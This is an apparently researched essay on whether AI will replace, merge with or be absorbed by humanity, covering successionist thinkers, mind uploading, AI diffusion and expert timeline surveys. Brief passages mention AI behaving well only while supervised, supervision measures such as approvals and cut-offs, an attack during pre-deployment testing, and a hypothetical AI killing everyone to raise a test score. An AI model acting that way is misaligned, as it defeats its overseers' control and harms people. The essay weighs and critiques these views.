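Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic case that AI will succeed humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038, and thought they would then surpass people and take over from them. Like Kurzweil after him, he relied on the falling cost of computing and an estimate of the brain's capacity, which he scaled up from the retina's. He also described how a robot surgeon might move a living person's mind into a computer layer by layer, so the book is partly a merger forecast. But the children in his title are machines built by people, which he thought would carry on our culture without our genes.

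Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on machines that learn by trial and reward. He told Patel in 2025 that succession to digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

- No government or shared view directs humanity as a whole.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
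- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last of these is the most doubtful. Humans dominate chimpanzees through superior intelligence, but the most intelligent humans seldom run their countries, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb worked for politicians. Sutton's claim becomes plausible if the gap in intelligence between machines and humans grows as large as the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and if machines can act on their own behalf. He also overstates the importance of lacking a world government. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without one, although AI is far more profitable and harder to give up.

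Even if Sutton is right on all four points, he has shown only that people will be disempowered, not that they will die out. He gives no date for the succession either.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella predicts something closer to extinction. In *Perchance to Dream*, Tangermann quotes him as writing that people at the big AI laboratories "know that AGI is likely to end humanity" and do not talk about it.

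### Predicting succession and welcoming it

Faggella also thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces this definition from a Wired report on a symposium he held for about 100 guests in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. On his podcast, he asks AI researchers and policy experts how to define and create such a successor. One episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is a conversation with Sutton.

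The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel describes a wider movement, whose members she calls AI successionists, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. They believe AI could become morally better than us, so they think it is wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values. They accept that people might go extinct as a result. Samuel found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at one of the movement's symposiums, though attending does not mean they share its views.

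Successionists often move from the claim that AI will replace us to the claim that it should. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton writes that one can regard AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". But something isn't good just because it is inevitable, and hardly anyone thinks we should embrace disease because everyone will die.

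Someone can also hold one of the two claims without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to replace humanity if companies continue as they are, and they think it would be a catastrophe. Someone else might think a wise AI successor would be wonderful but that nobody will build one for a thousand years. Faggella's standard could even be a reason to halt AI development, since a system that killed everyone to improve its score on a test would not be a worthy successor.

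Sutton has other reasons for his optimism. He told Patel that humanity's record is poor, and that the arrival of designed minds is one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He also thinks it wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. That may be a good reason to give some AI systems rights if they have experiences, but it is not a reason to hand them control of the world.

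Samuel answers the appeal to the universe by arguing that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. *Alignment and succession*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly argues that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they deserve to survive. One commenter answers that a person could come to love an AI and choose it as a descendant instead of having biological children. That may be so, but that person would be choosing only for their own family, while successionists are talking about every family.

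*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build a technology they think could kill everyone feel torn, and that believing their work serves a higher purpose brings them relief. This may well explain why the idea is popular in AI companies, but the idea could still be true.

### Would the person survive?

Much of the appeal of a merger is that people hope to survive it and perhaps never die. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) asks separately whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

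Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Others, including Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with tiny devices, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. The person behaves normally throughout and notices nothing. If the person had no experiences by the end, then either consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would probably remain.

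However, people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind. These patients do walk into furniture, though, which Chalmers's subject would not do. Chalmers's argument also assumes that a device could copy everything that matters about a neuron, which nobody has shown.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts up a digital copy, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, lives on. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave if the scan had destroyed the original brain. But suppose instead that devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. It seems wrong to say that Dave dies in any particular month, yet after 100 months none of his original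 brain is left. Chalmers is inclined to think that people could survive uploading, but he says he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain.

Kurzweil (2002) faced the same problem in *Who am I?*. He argued that copying him and then destroying the original would end him, and that gradual replacement would too, because it leads to exactly the same state. But our bodies replace their own molecules all the time, and we do not think that this kills us. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he concludes that a person is a pattern, like the shape of a river whose water keeps changing, and that gradual implants would not interrupt it. The comparison between implants and the body's own replacement of molecules is weaker than he suggests, because most neurons in the neocortex are as old as the person, and when the body does replace a molecule, it uses another of the same kind.

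Kurzweil's scenario postpones the problem. In the 2030s the devices would be added to a living brain, so switching them on need not kill anyone. The problem would arise later, when the brain died and the part in the cloud kept running. If that part were a million times larger than the brain, Kurzweil could say that very little of the person had died. Someone who thinks a person is a living organism would say that the person was dead and that what remained was a program with the same memories.

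### What a human would add

Kurzweil writes that a neuron goes through at most several hundred cycles per second, and a computer chip several billion. The biological part of a merged mind would slow down the whole mind if the rest had to wait for it. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological core altogether. Moravec went further in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, arguing that an uploaded human would have to keep replacing slow, human ways of thinking with better ones to stay competitive, and would eventually become an AI.

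Chess is a small precedent. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs then improved until human advice was more likely to hurt than help.

The best reply is that humans would contribute the goals. Older parts of the human brain produce hunger, fear and affection, and the neocortex spends much of its time serving them, even though it is far better at reasoning. A biological brain might provide goals for a vast artificial extension in the same way. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the related argument that people will struggle to keep their hold on the world unless they fuse with machines. But the extension would have to keep serving the brain after becoming much more capable than it, which is the alignment problem within a single person. A merger therefore depends on alignment research succeeding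 and can't replace it.

### Does a merger also end the species?

Émile Torres thinks the argument between people who want to merge with AI and people who want AI heirs hides what they have in common. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that articles by Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström give the impression that successionism is the only view in Silicon Valley that would end the species. In Torres's account, many opponents of successionism also want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's plan for avoiding human extinction would itself cause it, because digital minds would no longer be Homo sapiens.

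Whether this is right depends on how far the merger goes. The authors actually predict quite different things:

| Author | Date given | Outcome for Homo sapiens |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Merger by 2045 | Posthuman minds, but no extinction while people still have biological children |
| Altman in 2017 | Reports guesses of 2025 to 2075 | Pseudo-extinction in a loose sense if everyone uploads, none if "merging" means using chatbots |
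| Moravec | Human-level robots by about 2038 | Eventual extinction, with machine successors |
| Sutton | None for succession | Disempowerment, and possibly extinction |
| Faggella | None | Probable extinction, with a worthy successor if people build one |

Kurzweil's merger would not end the species in 2045. Two people with cloud-connected brains could still have a baby, who would inherit none of the hardware, so each generation would be born as ordinary Homo sapiens and converted later. Kurzweil does write of "the last generation of the world as we knew it", but the phrase refers to the world rather than the species. Torres would be right that a complete move to digital bodies would end the species, if everyone took part and nobody had biological children.

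Most people might refuse, as Torres expects. Some posthumanists say they would be glad to live alongside those who did. Torres finds this implausible because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up land and energy that the posthumans wanted. This resembles the argument that a superintelligence would have no reason to spare us, but it is weaker here because posthumans who had once been human might have unmodified parents and friends and remember why they cared about them. The Amish restrict their use of technology and live within a far more powerful society, yet their population doubles roughly every twenty years. But their neighbours are the same species and bound by the same laws, and stronger peoples have often treated weaker ones badly.

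The Truthdig essay overstates Altman's view when it reports him as saying that AI and the merged would enslave everyone else. In the 2016 interview it quotes, he was talking about a future without a merger, in which either humans enslave AI or AI enslaves humans. He did not say that people who stayed out of a merger would be enslaved.

### Descendants who remember us

Defenders of both views can accept that Homo sapiens would end and deny that this would be a loss. Every generation gives way to another, and few people mourn the ancestral species that gradually became us. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec called intelligent machines our progeny and advised people to give them every advantage, then bow out when humans had nothing left to contribute. Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he replied,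 "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", when a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity.

The comparison with children works best for a slow, voluntary change in which nobody dies early. Descent from humans does not guarantee that a successor will be good. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a generation of them. A successor's values matter at least as much as its origin. If our successors had no experiences at all, their memories of us would not continue humanity any more than a library does.

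Uploads or merged humans would at least remember human lives as their own. AIs have a weaker claim to be our heirs. It is weaker still if, as Sutton expects, future AI learns from its own experience instead of from human data, because it would then probably take less from us than today's chatbots do. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. But he predicts that the most intelligent beings will gain power whether or not anyone agrees, and if he is right, people who do not want to be succeeded will have no way to refuse.

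## The view that humanity will continue and absorb AI

Nobody has to do anything special for Homo sapiens to carry on. People went on having children while steam power, electricity and the internet spread, and they will continue to unless something kills nearly everyone or changes what kind of children are born. Either would take an enormous amount of action in the physical world. People who expect humanity to absorb AI think a clever program is far from doing either, and that there will be many chances to intervene.

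The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change the economy over decades. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They describe all this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

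### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. They later split diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use the product, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change in response to it.

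Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, uses programming as its example. The models are the method, and the coding agents built on them are the product. Early adopters first let the agents write code with little oversight, then learned more careful ways of working. Adaptation might mean that each team has its own custom software and that software companies disappear, though Narayanan calls this speculation. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun even in programming, which adopted AI earlier than most fields.

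AI adoption is slow because much of it depends on people agreeing to change things together. An individual can learn a new program in a few weeks, but a hospital has to consider malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. A better model does not remove these obstacles. They therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. That is consistent, but it also means that laboratory progress can hardly ever count as evidence against them. The fairer test of their economic argument is how fast AI spreads.

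### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. A factory at that time had one large steam engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. The first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The software company Cutover explains that engineers called this group drive. It saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

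The larger gain came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But they first had to learn which arrangements worked better, then retrain workers and replace buildings that still had years of use left. Electricity did not supply 75% of manufacturing power until 1929, according to Cutover. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* reports a gap of nearly 40 years between Edison's first power station and visible gains in the productivity statistics.

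Protocolized's *Durable AI Adoption*, drawing on the historian Warren Devine, reports that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards. At the earlier rate it would double in about 54 years, and at the later rate in about 23. Electricity contributed, but so did rising wages after the First World War, which gave owners more reason to save labour. The economist Paul David popularised the comparison between electricity and computers in a 1990 paper, and the technology publisher O'Reilly concludes from it that spreading a new technology is an organisational problem rather than a technical one.

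The comparison with electricity has limits because AI, unlike an electric motor, can help a firm reorganise itself, and it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. But even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the delay is short compared with the period covered by the last-generations claim. The interval from 1882 to 1929 was 47 years. The same interval from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 ends in 2069, when many of today's children will be in their forties and fifties. Slow diffusion makes a sudden end to ordinary life less likely, but it leaves plenty of time for large changes before 2100.

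### Why they expect people to keep control

A slow spread would only postpone the trouble if people eventually lost control of the AI they had adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. They say this argument and the one about slow spread don't depend on each other. Engineers already run plenty of equipment they don't fully trust. They can limit an AI's access to what its task requires, record what it does, build in automatic cut-offs and require a person's approval for important steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work. Firms also have a commercial reason to try an AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones.

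This is a useful answer to Yudkowsky and Soares because even an AI with alien goals can do little harm if it never gets the means. But they also warn that an AI may behave well only while it is supervised, so a good record on minor tasks would be weaker evidence than it is for most tools. Competing firms may also drop the approvals that slow them down, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more direct problem for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. The attack fell very far short of a takeover, but it happened during a test before deployment, when by their argument there should be least to worry about.

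### Three technical sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI research stalling. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy have doubts about the technology itself, for different reasons.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people know about the physical world. A young child learns from sight and touch that unsupported objects fall, and can imagine the result of an action before trying it. LeCun wants machines to learn this kind of world model from video and other sensory data and use it to plan. He still expects machines to surpass people eventually, and he left Meta to build the kind he thinks could do it.

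Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, mainly objects that language models are unreliable. They can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, and they state falsehoods as fluently as facts. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, he thinks the way forward may be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

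In September 2026 he also answered Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, who had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that a case for extinction needs a motive, a superintelligence and an explanation of how the two would lead to the death of every human being. Marcus says he has never seen that explanation given with any sophistication. He thinks people who predict extinction know very little about war and underrate humanity, and he adds that their warnings have made the AI companies richer. However, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account a plausible picture of dangerous thinking inside the companies, though exaggerated about what AI will do soon.

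This is a good reply to forecasts of danger within five years, but a weaker one to forecasts of danger in fifty, because Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive at some point.

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the self-driving software team at Tesla, expects present methods to get much of the way to AGI. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade off because so much engineering remained. Agents could not learn continuously from experience or use a computer dependably. At Tesla he had learned that a good demonstration is only the start, and that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. Reliability matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds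 about 90% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own errors do much better than this.

A decade is short on the scale of generations, but Karpathy falls on the side of continuity because he expects AI to blend into ordinary economic growth, as computers did.

### Adoption in 2026

How fast AI is spreading depends on what one counts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, though the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that these figures measure access and light use. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering,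 fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in under five years. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, but a firm can count as a user without having reorganised anything.

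AI has had less effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This resembles the group-drive years, when owners had bought the motors but not yet rebuilt the factories. But the figures would look the same if AI were less useful than firms had hoped.

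The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from programming. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes it *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). With *k* at 2.8, a 30% rise implies that coding is about 36% of the work, so even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The estimate is rough because 180% was the largest effect the researchers found. The limit would also change if AI took over testing and planning.

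AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour falls 69 years after their median date for HLMI, but this gap is weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it seems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, and explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. But survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both dates, so much of the gap probably comes from how people react to differently worded questions.

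### What happens inside the laboratories

The main objection to the diffusion argument is that office adoption is a poor guide to AI companies' own use of AI. A laboratory that gives research to its own models develops, builds and uses them itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its rules. Its employees are also among the keenest users of AI. If its research sped up enough, a far more capable system could arrive while most firms were still learning to use the previous one.

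Nuclear weapons show that a technology can become dangerous before it spreads. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb in August 1945, less than seven years later. No economy had to reorganise around atomic energy first. Building the bomb did take a government's decision and a vast industrial project, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on human choices, but it didn't take the decades they emphasise.

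Narayanan answered the point about laboratories in a September 2026 post about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. He argued that handing over tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that automating the process is different from making faster progress. He noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and their output has risen only moderately. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He conceded that human control could break down if AI built its successors without people involved, and suggested that governments regulate such closed loops directly.

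This position is more guarded than Narayanan's original one. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that outside obstacles would limit AI even if it learned to improve itself, and acknowledged only in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. In Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. The case for continuity therefore depends partly on whether AI doing AI research would lead to runaway self-improvement, which cannot be determined from adoption figures.

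Sceptics also have a poor record on what AI would be able to do. Several statements from 2025 already look wrong or doubtful:

- *Money.* In May 2025, in AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus said that "nobody's going to make much money" from these models. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year. Revenue is not profit, and he had stressed how expensive the models are to run, so he may yet be half right.
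- *Coding.* Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents were of little help with the unusual code he was writing. By January 2026 he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them.
- *Persuasion.* Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors may be glad to have given, so this is not quite the predicted case, but it is uncomfortably close.

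In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding further progress implausible at every new generation of models. Alexander expects each generation to be more intelligent than the last, and models eventually to become more intelligent than people. Pinker's better argument is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Past errors about what models could do don't refute this argument, but they are a reason to distrust any case for continuity that depends on AI staying unable to do a particular task.

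### As large a change as farming or industry

Human life could change beyond recognition while the species carried on. Before farming began, about 12,000 years ago, a few million people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming brought cities, kings and writing. Industry later moved most workers in rich countries off the land and led families to have fewer children. People remained the same species through these changes. A hunter-gatherer from before farming would find almost nothing familiar in modern life, but could still have children with people living today.

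Many people who take AI seriously expect something on this scale. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* on his blog, says he doesn't know whether an intelligence explosion will happen but thinks it may not matter much in practice, because AI is improving so fast that it will look "godlike" by 2040 either way. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept that machines will outperform people at most mental work and still doubt that the world will be transformed within a few years.

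Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is already the middle ground, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that a change as big as electricity still feels rather abnormal, and Narayanan agreed that everyone should take it seriously. He and Kapoor are wary of blending their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. They think the two rest on such different ideas of cause and effect that a mixture may contradict itself. But a person can consistently expect both that superhuman machines will exist by 2040 and that ordinary human babies will still be born in 2100.

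Neither position covers the more distant future in much detail. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and when they ask what comes after it, they answer, "We do not know." Harari's timeframe of a century or two extends well beyond the period they are willing to discuss.

The comparison with farming and industry is also least reliable on the most important point, which is whether the powerful will still need ordinary people. Kings needed peasants and factory owners needed workers, which gave ordinary people leverage that Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to remove. Homo sapiens could still survive without that leverage as long as people kept control of the machines, or the machines had some reason to leave them alone.

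## When experts expect AI to match people

Published forecasts for human-level AI range from "it already exists" to 2098. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from how the question is worded. A forecaster who requires a machine to beat every kind of worker, including surgeons and plumbers, will give a later date than one who requires it only to pass a hard conversation test.

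### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, mainly to ask when they expect HLMI, machines that do every task better than human workers and cost less. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) specifies that the machines must work unaided. Respondents should judge feasibility alone and ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They should also assume that science continues without major disruption, so the forecasts leave out the chance that a war or a worldwide ban delays progress.

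In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The date barely changed in 2022, when it was 2060, but then fell to 2047 in the October 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) points out that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

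The forecast date moved most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of that change could reflect different respondents. It used the same six venues in 2024, and the date still moved five years earlier.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at those venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate matters most if people's beliefs affect whether they reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied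 that year. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply than others, and those of them who did reply expected HLMI earlier. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. If the company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, a survey with more of them would give an earlier date. But 25 people is a small group, and someone can doubt explosive growth and still expect HLMI soon. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys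 of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can do. Both biases could be present, since people who doubt AI are less likely to make a career of it, and the most convinced may go to the companies.

The 2042 figure is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the year by which half of them expect HLMI. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely HLMI is by certain years, and asks others in which year the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. If half of the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain that it would not arrive before 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years, although no respondent thought the chance was 50% at any time. The real answers are less extreme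 but still vary widely. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In December 2024 the combined forecast for this was 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for HLMI.

The gap is large, and it is also in the wrong direction. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Researchers who thought carefully about both should expect machines to manage every occupation no later than every task. AI Impacts assigns questions at random and mostly compares the answers of different people, so few individuals contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population, so their forecasts should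 be close.

Nobody knows why they aren't. One plausible reason is the order of the questions. Before respondents reach the question about full automation, they consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they think machines will take over last. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon will think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later date might be the more considered one. But someone who pictures one difficult job may also give too much weight to how people do it now and forget that a machine might do it differently.

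The wording of the question shifts the forecast date three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did, so any single date from these surveys is weak evidence. The trend toward earlier dates is better supported, because the date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, he combines the two questions and gets a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A child born in 2026 would be 22 at the start of that range and 77 at the end. The range is closer than a single year to what the researchers as a group believe.

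### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so people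 who get better at their jobs with AI do not raise the bar. A footnote instead describes AGI as AI outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder in one respect and easier in another.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

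News reports often leave out the "if". Multiplying the two sets of figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, some years after the quoted median. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

LEAP's standard is easier than HLMI in most ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet the LEAP experts' date is eight years later than the AI Impacts researchers' 2042, even though the LEAP experts answered more than a year after them, following much further progress. The LEAP experts include economists and others outside machine learning, which may partly explain the difference. They also had to predict what a panel would agree to, and panels may be slow to agree.

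A dispute in late 2025 showed how much that kind of question can mislead. In an earlier wave, the institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario included AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that it would occur.

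Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected that nobody had asked the experts for that chance. Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", leaving it a minority opinion, while the other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report. Comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quote the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The old version still circulates, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it in a summary of the panel's results the following month.

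The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

### Metaculus, scenario writers and company heads

Metaculus is a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy. In July 2026, its median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Longterm Wiki reproduces some of the criteria. The system must pass a Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it. It must also, with suitable robotic equipment, assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. One success is enough for each of these two tests. The other criteria cover exam questions and programming problems. A system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most jobs. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly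 general AI", with easier tests and a median of August 2028.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor were wary of blending with their own view, has AI matching the best engineers at all coding by March 2027, at much greater speed and lower cost. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario is one detailed story rather than a median forecast. Kokotajlo himself expected AGI in about 2028 when the group published it in April 2025, and in around 2030 by that November. If 2027 passes without such advances, that will count against the scenario much more than against the median forecast.

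The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to the LEAP findings that Wladawsky-Berger summarises. They see unreleased models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also raise money on these expectations and define human-level AI loosely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, but added that it could take much longer. Newspapers tend to report such earliest dates as central estimates.

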